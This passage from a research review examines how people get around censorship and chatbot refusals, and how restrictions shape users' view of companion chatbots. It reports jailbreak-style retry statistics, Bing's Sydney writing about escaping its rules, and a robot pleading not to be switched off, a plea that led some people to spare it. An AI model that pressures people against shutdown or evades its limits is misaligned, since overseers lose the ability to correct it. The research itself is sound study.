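Circumvention can also rise without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the weeks after Wuhan went into lockdown on January 23, 2020. The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland China rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, then settled about 10 percent above it. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level 30 days later. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government had blocked since 2015, grew from 12.8 million a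 day in December 2019 to 14.7 million a day between mid-February and the end of April. (The Wikipedia figures include readers outside China.)

Chang and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia traffic from China rose because people stuck at home spent more time online. They looked at Wikipedia in Italian, German, Persian and Russian, the languages of countries that had early outbreaks but didn't block the site, and found no similar increase in reading about sensitive political topics unrelated to the virus. More time online might explain some of the extra traffic in China, but it doesn't easily explain why Chinese readers in particular turned to long-censored history.

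### Free access that few students used

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students a way around the Firewall and observed whether they used it. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in 2015 and set aside 331 who already had a circumvention tool. They then randomly offered 963 of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable service worth $25 a month.

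According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, only 55 percent of the students who got the circumvention service without further encouragement activated it, while 86 percent of students who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5 percent of the circumvention service's active users regularly read foreign news.

Fear of surveillance doesn't seem to be the main reason. The user agreement stated that the service logged students' browsing, but 77 percent of male and 62 percent of female participants used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. Reading about politics might have seemed riskier, but small payments were enough to get students to do it.

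Chen and Yang tested this by encouraging 650 of the students with free access to visit foreign news sites. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked sites and how their coverage differed from Chinese news, but these had little effect on what the students read. They then offered $2.50 for a correct answer in each of four quizzes based on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students who had activated the service began spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site, and they continued to read it after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew access.

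The students who most wanted uncensored access probably already had it, so the experiment measures demand among those who hadn't bothered to get it. Yang suggests in *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) that growing up with a blocked internet may itself have kept demand low. Unlike the people who lost Instagram, these students weren't in the habit of using the blocked sites.

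The three cases suggest some conditions under which people circumvent a block:

| | Instagram block | COVID-19 crisis | Free service for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of access | Yes | No | No |
| Established habit | Yes | Not for new users | No |
| Known way around | VPN apps | VPN apps | Free and already provided |
| Reason to care | Friends and photos | Health and safety | Weak until the paid quizzes |
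| What people did | Many got VPNs | Twitter use rose 40%, then settled 10% above normal | 55% activated it, but few read foreign news |

The crisis shows that people can look for a way around a block without having suddenly lost a habit. In the student experiment, an easy way around was not enough to lead to circumvention. Of the conditions in the table, only having a reason to care rose and fell with circumvention, but the cases differ in so many other ways that its influence is only a hypothesis.

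Hobbs and Roberts also expect more circumvention when people have no good substitute and little risk of punishment. Chatbot users usually face little risk from retrying, but they can often switch to a rival chatbot. Someone who loses a model they use every day may be more like an Instagram user, while someone with an idle question may be more like the students.

### Coded spelling after hashtag bans

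When a platform bans particular words, people can get around the ban by changing the spelling, which is easier than using a VPN. In 2012, after a widely read article about blogs that promoted eating disorders, Instagram and other platforms announced plans to limit such content. Instagram blocked searches for some of the hashtags, and users adopted altered versions.

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied these altered hashtags in a 2016 paper. They found that the new spellings gave people more content to view and engage with, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). Posts with altered hashtags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the larger eating disorder community.

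This doesn't necessarily mean that the ban made anyone's posts more extreme. Suppose 1,000 people use a hashtag and 100 of them write about self-harm. After a ban, 300 people move to new spellings, including 60 of those 100. The share who write about self-harm doubles from 10 to 20 percent, even though everyone who moved writes the same things as before. To find out whether the ban backfired overall, researchers would also need to know what happened to the 700 people who stopped using the hashtag.

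The ban could still have harmed the people who moved, because more of the posts they saw would come from others in serious distress. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers proposed instead keeping the hashtags searchable but showing links to organizations that offer help.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analyzed more than two million Instagram posts from this community and found that altered spellings became more common over time. They note that distinctive language also builds solidarity and separates a community from outsiders. A spelling that people first used to avoid a ban may therefore survive as a sign of belonging. If so, its growth would overstate how many people were still trying to evade the ban, and the ban would have helped give the group an identity.

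Coded hashtags are useful only if other people learn them, which makes them fairly easy for researchers to find. Someone who rewords a question to a chatbot doesn't need other people to see it, so researchers have to look for it in the chat logs.

### What chatbot users do after a refusal

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a version with 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Like Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena, the study left out much of the relevant material. It excluded conversations that began with an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial or explicit.

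Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request. The comparison is possible because chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. For example, one request for a story appeared word for word in 10 conversations, and the model refused it nine times.

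The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a 2023 website where people could try different models. Kireyev studied 15 models, some of them in two sets of conversations. Of the 19 resulting samples, 13 were large and varied enough for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. These are some of the estimates:

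| Model | Conversations | Change in the chance of another message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Riskier | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Riskier | −13.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Riskier | −9.8 points |
| GPT-4o | General | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | Riskier | −2.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Riskier | +8.2 points (not significant) |

Users of the November 2023 model continued after roughly 36 to 41 percent of replies that weren't refusals, so a drop of 13 points is large. Ignoring the content of requests would have exaggerated the effect for some models. With one small model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjusting for the content of requests. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot replies.

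These results suggest that users often leave a conversation after a refusal instead of continuing to push for an answer. But someone who leaves may open a new conversation and ask again. In the three largest sets of riskier WildChat conversations, both requests came from the same internet address in 77 to 84 percent of the closely matched pairs. If a user opens a new conversation after every refusal, each refused conversation ends after one exchange, and the study counts it as disengagement.

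Kireyev also matched requests only across different addresses and found that the negative effects were at least as large. But a person who got a refusal could still have asked again in another conversation. The drop in replies is therefore good evidence that refusals end conversations, but weaker evidence that people give up.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo sample shows what persistence looks like. After a refusal, 41 percent of users' next messages were blank, which Kireyev interprets as requests for another attempt. Of the messages with text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the original request. Together these make up

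0.41 + 0.59 × 0.78 ≈ 0.87,

or 87 percent of the messages that followed a refusal. About 17 percent of the messages with text used tactics associated with jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its limits), compared with 5 percent after an answer.

These percentages leave out everyone who didn't reply, and the sample includes many risky requests by design. Three-quarters of its conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. When Kireyev compared only requests from different addresses, the increase in replies shrank from 8.2 points to a statistically insignificant 1.9. A persistent group of users seems to have produced most of the increase.

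Retrying is also common when nothing has been refused. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat messages by purpose and found that 27 percent opened a conversation and 31 percent were new attempts at an earlier request. Retries therefore made up about 42 percent of follow-up messages (31 ÷ 73), and most included some feedback on what was wrong with the answer. The 78 percent in Kireyev's sample is much higher, but the studies used different definitions and conversations, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the refusals increased retrying.

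Kireyev's data may also show an effect of explaining refusals. For the November 2023 model, refusals shorter than the median lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 points, while longer ones lowered it by 9.6 points. The longer refusals may have included reasons or alternatives, which participants in the laboratory experiments preferred. But the model may also have given longer refusals to different kinds of requests. Another message isn't necessarily a good sign either, since the user could be saying thank you or trying again to get the refused answer.

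Kireyev warns that both websites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users. Most of the models are also old, and the wording of refusals has since changed.

### Why people try to get past a refusal

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least once a week. In mid-2024, 58 percent of those who answered the question said a chatbot had never refused them a task, 22 percent said it had happened once, and 20 percent said it had happened several times.

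Grosse and Ebert report that 28 percent of respondents had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. The respondents who hadn't tried include people who had never been refused. Of the 338 people who had been refused and answered the follow-up question, 231 (about 68 percent) had tried at least once.

The survey counts people who have ever tried to get around a refusal, while the chat logs record what happened after each one, so their rates of resistance can differ without conflicting. Someone who gave up after nine refusals and retried after the tenth would count in the survey as having tried, but the logs would show that person leaving after nine of the ten refusals.

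Grosse and Ebert also asked the 231 people about their motives, and people could choose more than one:

| Motive | People |
|---|---|
| Exploring what the chatbot could do and where its limits were | 129 |
| Entertainment | 121 |
| Getting specific information | 120 |

Two people wrote in other reasons. One was working on a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. In cases like these, a retry corrects what the user sees as a false positive.

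Only about half of the 231 said they wanted specific information. The limit itself may have attracted many of the others. Their answers fit either reactance or curiosity about a new technology, and the questionnaire didn't list anger or a feeling of lost freedom as a motive. Grosse and Ebert question whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behavior. A better explanation of a block might satisfy someone who thinks the chatbot misunderstood them, but it probably won't discourage someone who treats the filter as a game.

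### Whether a notice creates the urge or only reveals the block

A block notice might lead to circumvention by making people want to defy the restriction, as reactance theory predicts. Or it might only tell people who already want the content that they haven't received it. Visible blocks would produce more circumvention attempts than hidden ones in both cases, but the notice would create a new desire only in the first.

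Chen and Yang report one case in which a block may have created new interest in the blocked site. In April 2016 the Firewall blocked *The Economist* after it covered repressive policies by Chinese leaders. Students who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the magazine's site. However, these students were probably already more interested in the magazine, and the coverage that led to the block was itself a reason to visit.

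However, the same experiment provides some evidence that learning about a block doesn't by itself make people want to get around it. Randomly chosen students received newsletters saying that certain news sites were blocked and that those sites reported sensitive events differently, but the students didn't respond by reading more foreign news. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most students already knew about circumvention tools, and reading about a block is less provoking than running into one.

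Chat logs can't show whether users try to get around a refusal because it withholds content or because it tells them so, since a refusal does both. Researchers could separate the two explanations in an experiment by giving everyone the same general answer, telling only some participants that safety rules had limited it, and letting everyone reply. A third group, told only that the answer was incomplete, would show whether people react to learning that information is missing or to learning that somebody restricted it.

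The researchers would also have to check whether participants found the missing information anywhere, including through a search engine or another chatbot. Counting retries in the original conversation would make silent interventions look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 people want a detail that a chatbot withholds:

| | Open refusal | Silent, incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the chatbot again | 60 | 30 |
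| Look elsewhere | 20 | 20 |
| Stop looking | 20 | 50 |
| Attempts that the company recognizes as circumvention | 60 | 0 |

In this invented example, silence reduces the number of people who keep looking from 80 to 50, but the company sees that number fall from 60 to zero. The 30 people who ask again don't know about the restriction, so their messages look like ordinary requests for more detail. These messages also don't fit the usual idea of circumvention, even if one of them gets the user the withheld content.

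Hidden censorship may still reduce circumvention, because people who don't notice that something is missing have no reason to look for it. China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, and Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have gradually led people to stop using it without turning to VPNs. Chang and colleagues note that less visible censorship could help governments avoid gateway effects. These are plausible interpretations of what governments did, but neither study compared a visible block with a hidden one on the same website.

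Hiding a restriction could also deprive determined users of the feedback they need to probe a filter, as Anthropic argued. But a chat log without recognizable circumvention attempts can't confirm this. Like Reddit users whose posts stop being removed, these users may have given up or found a workaround that nobody detected.

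## Whether restrictions make users see a chatbot as a person being silenced

People who try to get past a filter often want blocked information, but users of companion chatbots may want to bring back a personality they knew. When a chatbot suddenly turns cold, or its words vanish from the screen, users see conflicting behavior and could conclude that the warmer version is its real self and that the company is silencing it. If so, visible restrictions make users anthropomorphize the chatbot more.

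A visible filter might also have the opposite effect and make the chatbot seem less like a person. It might remind users that they are dealing with a company's software, because a friend's words don't disappear mid-sentence and get replaced by an error message.

Psychologists usually use two dimensions to measure how much of a mind people see in something. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) calls them agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensations and feelings). It cites research in which people rated ChatGPT higher in agency than in experience, and raised both ratings after seeing its responses to three short prompts. These ratings measure what people believe and can't show whether AI systems have minds.

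To believe that a chatbot is being silenced, a user must think that it wants to say something and that somebody is stopping it. A user can see some agency in a chatbot without believing this. Grief over a changed chatbot doesn't prove that a user believes this either, since readers can mourn a fictional character without thinking the character exists.

### Sydney and Replika

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney and wrote about its feelings. When the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose asked about its "shadow self," or hidden desires, it listed destructive wishes. A generic error message then replaced the list. Within days of his article, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney, and others called for its freedom, at least partly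 as a joke.

These reactions are consistent with users seeing the chatbot as a person being silenced. But the chatbot had written about wanting to escape its rules before Microsoft shortened the conversations, so users could have taken the idea from its own text. The episode also doesn't show how many people meant what they wrote.

Researchers know more about Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, and a companion that had joined in before now replied, "let's change the subject."

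In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the update to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described losing it altogether.

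The change affected users of the free version as well as those who had paid for erotic role-play, according to De Freitas and colleagues. They cite Hanson and Bolthouse's 2024 study of Reddit discussions, in which users reported changes in their Replikas' personalities. But they also criticize that study and several others as anecdotal, since such accounts can't establish that the app caused users' distress.

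Some users reacted like dissatisfied customers. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 before the change to 321 after it, compared with 63 posts that mentioned mental health problems after the change. Users who ask for a refund are treating Replika as a product, which fits the prediction that restrictions remind people that they are using software. But someone who believes the company took away their partner may also want a refund, so word counts can't show what users believed.

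De Freitas and colleagues explain the distress through identity discontinuity, the feeling that the original companion no longer exists. A user who thinks the companion has been silenced believes instead that it is still there behind the filter and could be rescued. Users who searched for workarounds may have believed this, or they may just have wanted the role-play back.

In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Average mourning, on a 100-point scale, was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold. It was 39 if the companion turned cold but the company let users return to the old version. In another experiment, 302 users imagined updates that made the companion more capable:

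| Imagined update | Original companion seemed lost | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to thousands of users and loves hundreds of them | 57 | 40 |

Even an improvement in its language skills made the companion seem considerably less like the original, so users can feel this kind of loss when nothing has been restricted. The experiments don't test the silencing hypothesis directly, because no scenario described a company holding a companion back against its wishes. Participants also read that the cold companion had "lost interest" in deep interactions, which encouraged them to think of it as a person with interests.

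### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o as an option within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Replacing the model was not a safety intervention, but users complained of a similar change in personality when OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations that September.

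Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag from 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said the model had a soul or that they were grieving for a friend.

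Most of this language describes a death or a departure. A user who identifies Rui with GPT-4o probably doesn't think that Rui is trapped inside GPT-5. The protest therefore shows that users strongly anthropomorphized the chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that they saw it as a person being silenced.

Lai also compared posts that mentioned a loss of choice with posts that didn't:

| Language in the post | Loss of choice mentioned | Not mentioned | Ratio (95% interval) |
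|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rights, consent or choice | 27.7% | 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28 to 2.68) |
| Friendship, souls, grief or betrayal | 19.3% | 13.4% | 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) |

Posts about lost choice contained somewhat more talk of friends and souls, as we would expect if feeling coerced made people see the model as a person, but the difference could be due to chance. Lai concludes that the loss of choice led people to demand rights rather than express stronger attachment. But the interval for attachment includes more than a doubling, so the data can't rule out a sizable link.

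The rights in question belonged to users, and few of the published examples demand anything on the model's behalf. But a user can demand more choice as a customer and still treat the model as a person, as one did in writing, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that people in the campaign discussed OpenAI about as much as the model. It sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme, assigning 8,548 to users' experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 to OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company. Blaming OpenAI fits both predictions, because users could blame it for making a faulty product or for taking away a friend.

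Users' impressions of a changed personality may also be unreliable. Many supporters of the campaign called the newer models "cold" or "soulless." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, doesn't attribute the difference to a loss of empathy. Users may have been reacting to another change in the replies, or to losing a model they were used to.

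*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a comment that shows how a visible warning can fail to stop a user from seeing a chatbot as a person. A Japanese user had triggered a red warning in ChatGPT and feared a ban, so they typed a dramatic farewell to the chatbot. Nothing happened, and "we laughed together at the false alarm." The user seems to have seen the warning as coming from the system and the chatbot as a companion on their side. This is the opposite of what the reminder hypothesis predicts, though it is a single anecdote from someone who already spoke to the chatbot as a friend.

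### Filtered romance on Character.AI and other apps

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and its filters restrict romantic and sexual role-play. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) studied 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. Most of the posts were about Replika or Character.AI.

One user asked whether their app had tightened its filter that month, because they could no longer kiss their "AI waifu" (an idealized fictional wife) on the neck. The filter sometimes deleted even scenes of the two going to the bedroom together. The user treats the filter as separate from the character and as an obstacle to the relationship. This is close to seeing the character as a person being silenced, though the post doesn't say that the character objected to the filter.

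Other users blamed the companion. Chang and colleagues found that users sometimes interpreted filtering as withdrawal or rejection, and described a Replika's reduced sexual interest as a change in its personality. A few suspected that human moderators were influencing the replies in real time, so the person they perceived was a moderator rather than a silenced chatbot.

Most of the posts were less romantic than these examples. About 31 percent were mainly about technical issues and 26 percent about the platform's rules and moderation, while 6 percent mainly expressed happiness with an AI partner. Chang and colleagues found that users were often frustrated with companies' opaque decisions. Users can still feel rejected by a companion when they know that a company runs it.

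With each year, the odds that a post was about platform rules rose by 36 percent, and the odds that it was about troubling chatbot behavior, a category that includes speculation about sentience, fell by 41 percent. This trend is consistent with the reminder hypothesis, but it could have other causes. Each post had only one category, so a surge of complaints about filters would reduce the share of every other category even if people speculated about sentience as often as before. The communities also changed, since all the 2017 posts came from a single Replika forum and many later ones came from Character.AI users.

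### Robots that object

Unlike online posts, experiments with robots can show whether a machine's appeal changes how people treat it, because the researchers decide whether the robot objects. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz reported in 2014 that a robot's protests and displays of distress could make people less willing to go through with a command.

A humanlike body doesn't seem essential. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, had people give orders to a humanoid or non-humanoid robot that verbally protested a command. In the initial results, the robot's appearance had no significant effect on what people did or on how much agency they saw in it. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, examined whether the protest had to be spoken. According to the subtitle, the evidence favors "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest," which makes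 the research more relevant to chatbots that communicate in text.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested a more emotional appeal in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. In a German laboratory, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot that the experimenter secretly controlled from another room. The robot joked and described its own tastes with some participants, and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

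Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Some said they had acted out of compassion or respect for the robot's wishes. Others were curious whether it would continue the interaction, or afraid of doing something wrong.

Among those who did switch the robot off, the average hesitation was:

| Robot's earlier manner | No objection | Objection |
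|---|---|---|
| Friendly and personal | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Strictly task-focused | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the friendly robot. They suggest that the task-focused robot's emotional plea clashed with participants' impression of it. Of the robot experiments, this one comes closest to testing an abrupt change of manner, but Nao went from machinelike to emotional, the opposite of a typical restriction such as Replika's change from affectionate to evasive. Hesitation times also varied widely in the group that averaged 14.4 seconds, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average.

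People might have hesitated longer just because they were surprised, so the delay doesn't show that they saw a mind in the robot. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants how humanlike and alive the robot seemed but used only the likeability ratings in their analysis. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 30 switched the robot off anyway.

The comparison with chatbots is also limited because the robot stated a wish. Deleting a chatbot's message doesn't express a wish, so the user has to imagine one. The experiment is therefore closer to the Sydney case, in which the chatbot wrote about its own desires, than to a case in which a filter deletes a recipe for fireworks.

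### "I won't" and "this request was blocked"

The wording of a refusal could influence whether users imagine a person behind it. Li and colleagues note that a refusal on ethical grounds presents the judgment as the model's own, while one that cites policy attributes it to somebody else's rule. In about 2 percent of their cases, a safety filter instead returned an error, which they point out isn't in the model's voice.

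Li and colleagues didn't test how users interpret these differences. The second column of this table is therefore inference:

| Wording | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|
| "I won't help with that." | The chatbot has its own values and made a decision |
| "I'm not allowed to discuss that." | The chatbot might want to help, but somebody is stopping it |
| "This request was blocked." | A system intervened, and the chatbot may have had no part in it |

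The middle wording seems most likely to suggest a silenced person, because it implies both a self and an outside constraint on it. It is also fairly rare, since few of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied cited the company's rules.

First-person wording doesn't have to imply personhood. A chatbot can use "I" while denying that it has an inner life, as in "as an AI, I have no feelings about this." An experiment that compares "I won't" with a system notice should keep such disclaimers the same in both conditions. Otherwise, either the pronoun or the denial could explain a difference in users' perceptions.

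A system notice could also have opposite effects on different users. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets may read "this request was blocked" as an ordinary software message, while someone in a romance with a character may read it as proof that an outsider has interrupted. If the character refused in the first person instead, the second user might no longer see a censor but might feel turned down by their partner. Replika's "let's change the subject" seems to have had this effect, since some users felt sexually rejected.

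Chang and colleagues expect that users would make fewer anthropomorphic guesses about changes to a companion if the changes were clearly announced. This is plausible for users who would otherwise invent a motive for the companion, but the study didn't compare announced changes with unannounced ones. The Japanese user's red warning suggests that knowing about a safety system doesn't always prevent such guesses.

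The refusal experiments provide little evidence on this question. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on refusals in creative writing, notes that reactions can vary with anthropomorphic language, but this doesn't show that such language makes people attribute more of a mind to the chatbot. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues used only first-person refusals, so it couldn't compare them with impersonal ones, and participants didn't rate whether the system could want or feel anything.

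In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants on average saw a moderate amount of agency in chatbots, but about 31 percent attributed control to the humans behind them. One participant called chatbots "pretty much tools." People with this view would probably see even a refusal worded as "I won't" as a company's decision.

### Who notices and who mourns

Much of the evidence comes from people who were attached to a chatbot before it changed. Chang and colleagues included only posts in which users disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 members of Replika communities, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend but less close than to a family member. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would expect to mourn different losses. Their ratings averaged 64 out of 100 for a Replika,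 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet.

People like these are more likely both to notice a restriction and to describe it as something that happened to a person. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 500 already see it as a person. The company adds a filter that changes nobody's view of the chatbot. If 40 percent of those 500 users complain online, and only 1 percent of the other 9,500 do, the share of complaints that come from people who see a person is

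200 ÷ (200 + 95) ≈ 0.68,

or 68 percent. A researcher who read only the complaints could easily conclude that the filter had caused widespread anthropomorphism.

The before-and-after comparison for Replika avoids part of this problem. Negative posts didn't rise in the same way over the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic role-play probably caused the reaction. But total posts rose from about 93 to 374 a day, so many of the people who posted afterward may not have posted before. The comparison also doesn't show whether any individual came to see their Replika as more of a person.

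*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares reactions to the Replika change and to the arrival of GPT-5. Users expressed sadness and mentioned total loss more often after the Replika change. In both cases, users who called the chatbot an attachment partner more often showed signs of poor mental health and wanted the old chatbot back. The simplest explanation is that these users were already attached, although the distress of losing a chatbot could also lead people to describe the relationship as closer than it had seemed before.

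A user's existing attitudes may determine whether an appeal works. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, the robot's objection made people with relatively favorable attitudes toward robots hesitate clearly longer, but had no significant effect on those with very negative attitudes. Selection and cause can therefore operate together, because a restriction can strengthen the impression of a person mainly in users who are already open to it.

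*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of users' traits from those of the chatbot's behavior. It used language models to simulate the users, since researchers can't randomly assign personalities to real people. Nine of the 13 traits tested, including relational needs, made simulated users attribute more of a mind to the chatbot. These attributions appeared early in the conversation, and the chatbot's conversational style didn't affect them. This favors the explanation that some users are already inclined to see a mind in a chatbot. But the simulated users may reflect how language models portray people rather than how people behave, and the reported comparisons cover style and memory, not filters or refusals.

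Researchers could run a better test with real users by recruiting people new to a companion chatbot and measuring how much of a mind they saw in it before anything changed. They would then randomly assign each person to see a first-person refusal, a system notice or a deleted message. They would need to ask separately whether the chatbot could feel, whether it was still the same individual, and whether it had wanted to say something else. If agreement rose only on the last question, that would be the clearest sign that a restriction had made users see the chatbot as a person being silenced.

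## Designing notices, appeals and oversight displays for AI systems

Companies have to word their notices before such experiments are done. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both told users about many automated blocks, but their notices differed in how much they revealed and in what a wrongly blocked user could do next.

### Notices in use in 2026

Some of OpenAI's models pause while a second automated check runs on a request that looks related to cyberattacks or dangerous biology. In June 2026 OpenAI published the exact messages shown to users. During the check, Codex users saw "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time," followed by an offer to retry with a faster, less capable model. If the answer failed the check, they saw "This content can't be shown."

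Some older versions displayed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk." The newer messages sound less accusatory, but they no longer name the topic. That could confuse people, because the check doesn't always concern the current request. After several risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything an account sends, and activity in Codex can lead to checks in ChatGPT, so someone asking for a recipe could get a safety notice because of programming they did last week.

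By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer quoted the messages, so the wording may have changed since June. The page still said that a notice doesn't by itself mean a user broke the rules. The June messages didn't include this reassurance, so only people who looked up the help page would have read it.

Developers who build on these models get more detail. For a blocked request, Anthropic's API returns a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, but both fields are empty if no category fits. The sample explanation in Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* begins by stating that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content." That wording implies wrongdoing, although Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger the same category. OpenAI's API returns an error with the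 code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Developers choose what to show their own users, so an app can show only an error message even when the API gave an explanation.

According to Anthropic, after a fallback in Claude's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. One false positive can therefore leave the weaker model answering later questions that no classifier flagged.

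OpenAI also lets people verify their identity for security work because, as its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains, "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or from someone planning to attack it. Knowing who sent the request helps tell the two apart. By November, each approval covered only a particular person or service, workspace, project and model, and specialist security models required a separate approval.

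### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed legal rules on notices. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a user's content, or suspend an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. OpenAI's message about blocked content would fall well short of that standard:

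| Article 17 requires | In OpenAI's message | On OpenAI's help page |
|---|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration | Content withheld | Content withheld |
| The facts behind the decision | Nothing | The general topics that the checks cover |
| Any use of automation | Nothing | Disclosed |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | Nothing | A pointer to the Usage Policies |
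| Ways to challenge the decision | Nothing | A thumbs-down button and customer support |

But Article 17 probably doesn't apply to an ordinary refusal. It covers restrictions on information that a user provided, and the model writes a chatbot's answer. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and their custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can publish). The paper accepts that the model's answers don't meet the definition. On this reading, OpenAI would owe a statement of reasons for removing someone's custom GPT, but not for declining to answer a question.

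Article 17 also lists suspension of part of the service. A week without access to a model fits that wording better than a blocked stored prompt does. A lawyer could argue that blocking the prompt also counts, but that argument seems weak when the user can ask another question immediately.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reads the Act more narrowly, arguing that it probably doesn't cover generative AI because these systems create content instead of spreading other people's. The European Commission has since rejected that view for at least part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, it made ChatGPT the first chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

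According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the designation brings risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers from January 2027. The designation doesn't add a duty to explain each refusal. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess risks from the chat function as well as from search, but they expect the Commission to settle such questions only during supervision. Article 17 applies only to hosting services, and lawyers disagree about whether a search engine counts as one.

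According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. This right might help someone rejected for a job based on an AI system's output, but not someone whose chatbot won't discuss viruses.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that knows how to contact a user generally has to tell them when it demotes their post, unless the post is bulk commercial spam. But the article probably doesn't require a company to tell users when it weakens a chatbot's answer.

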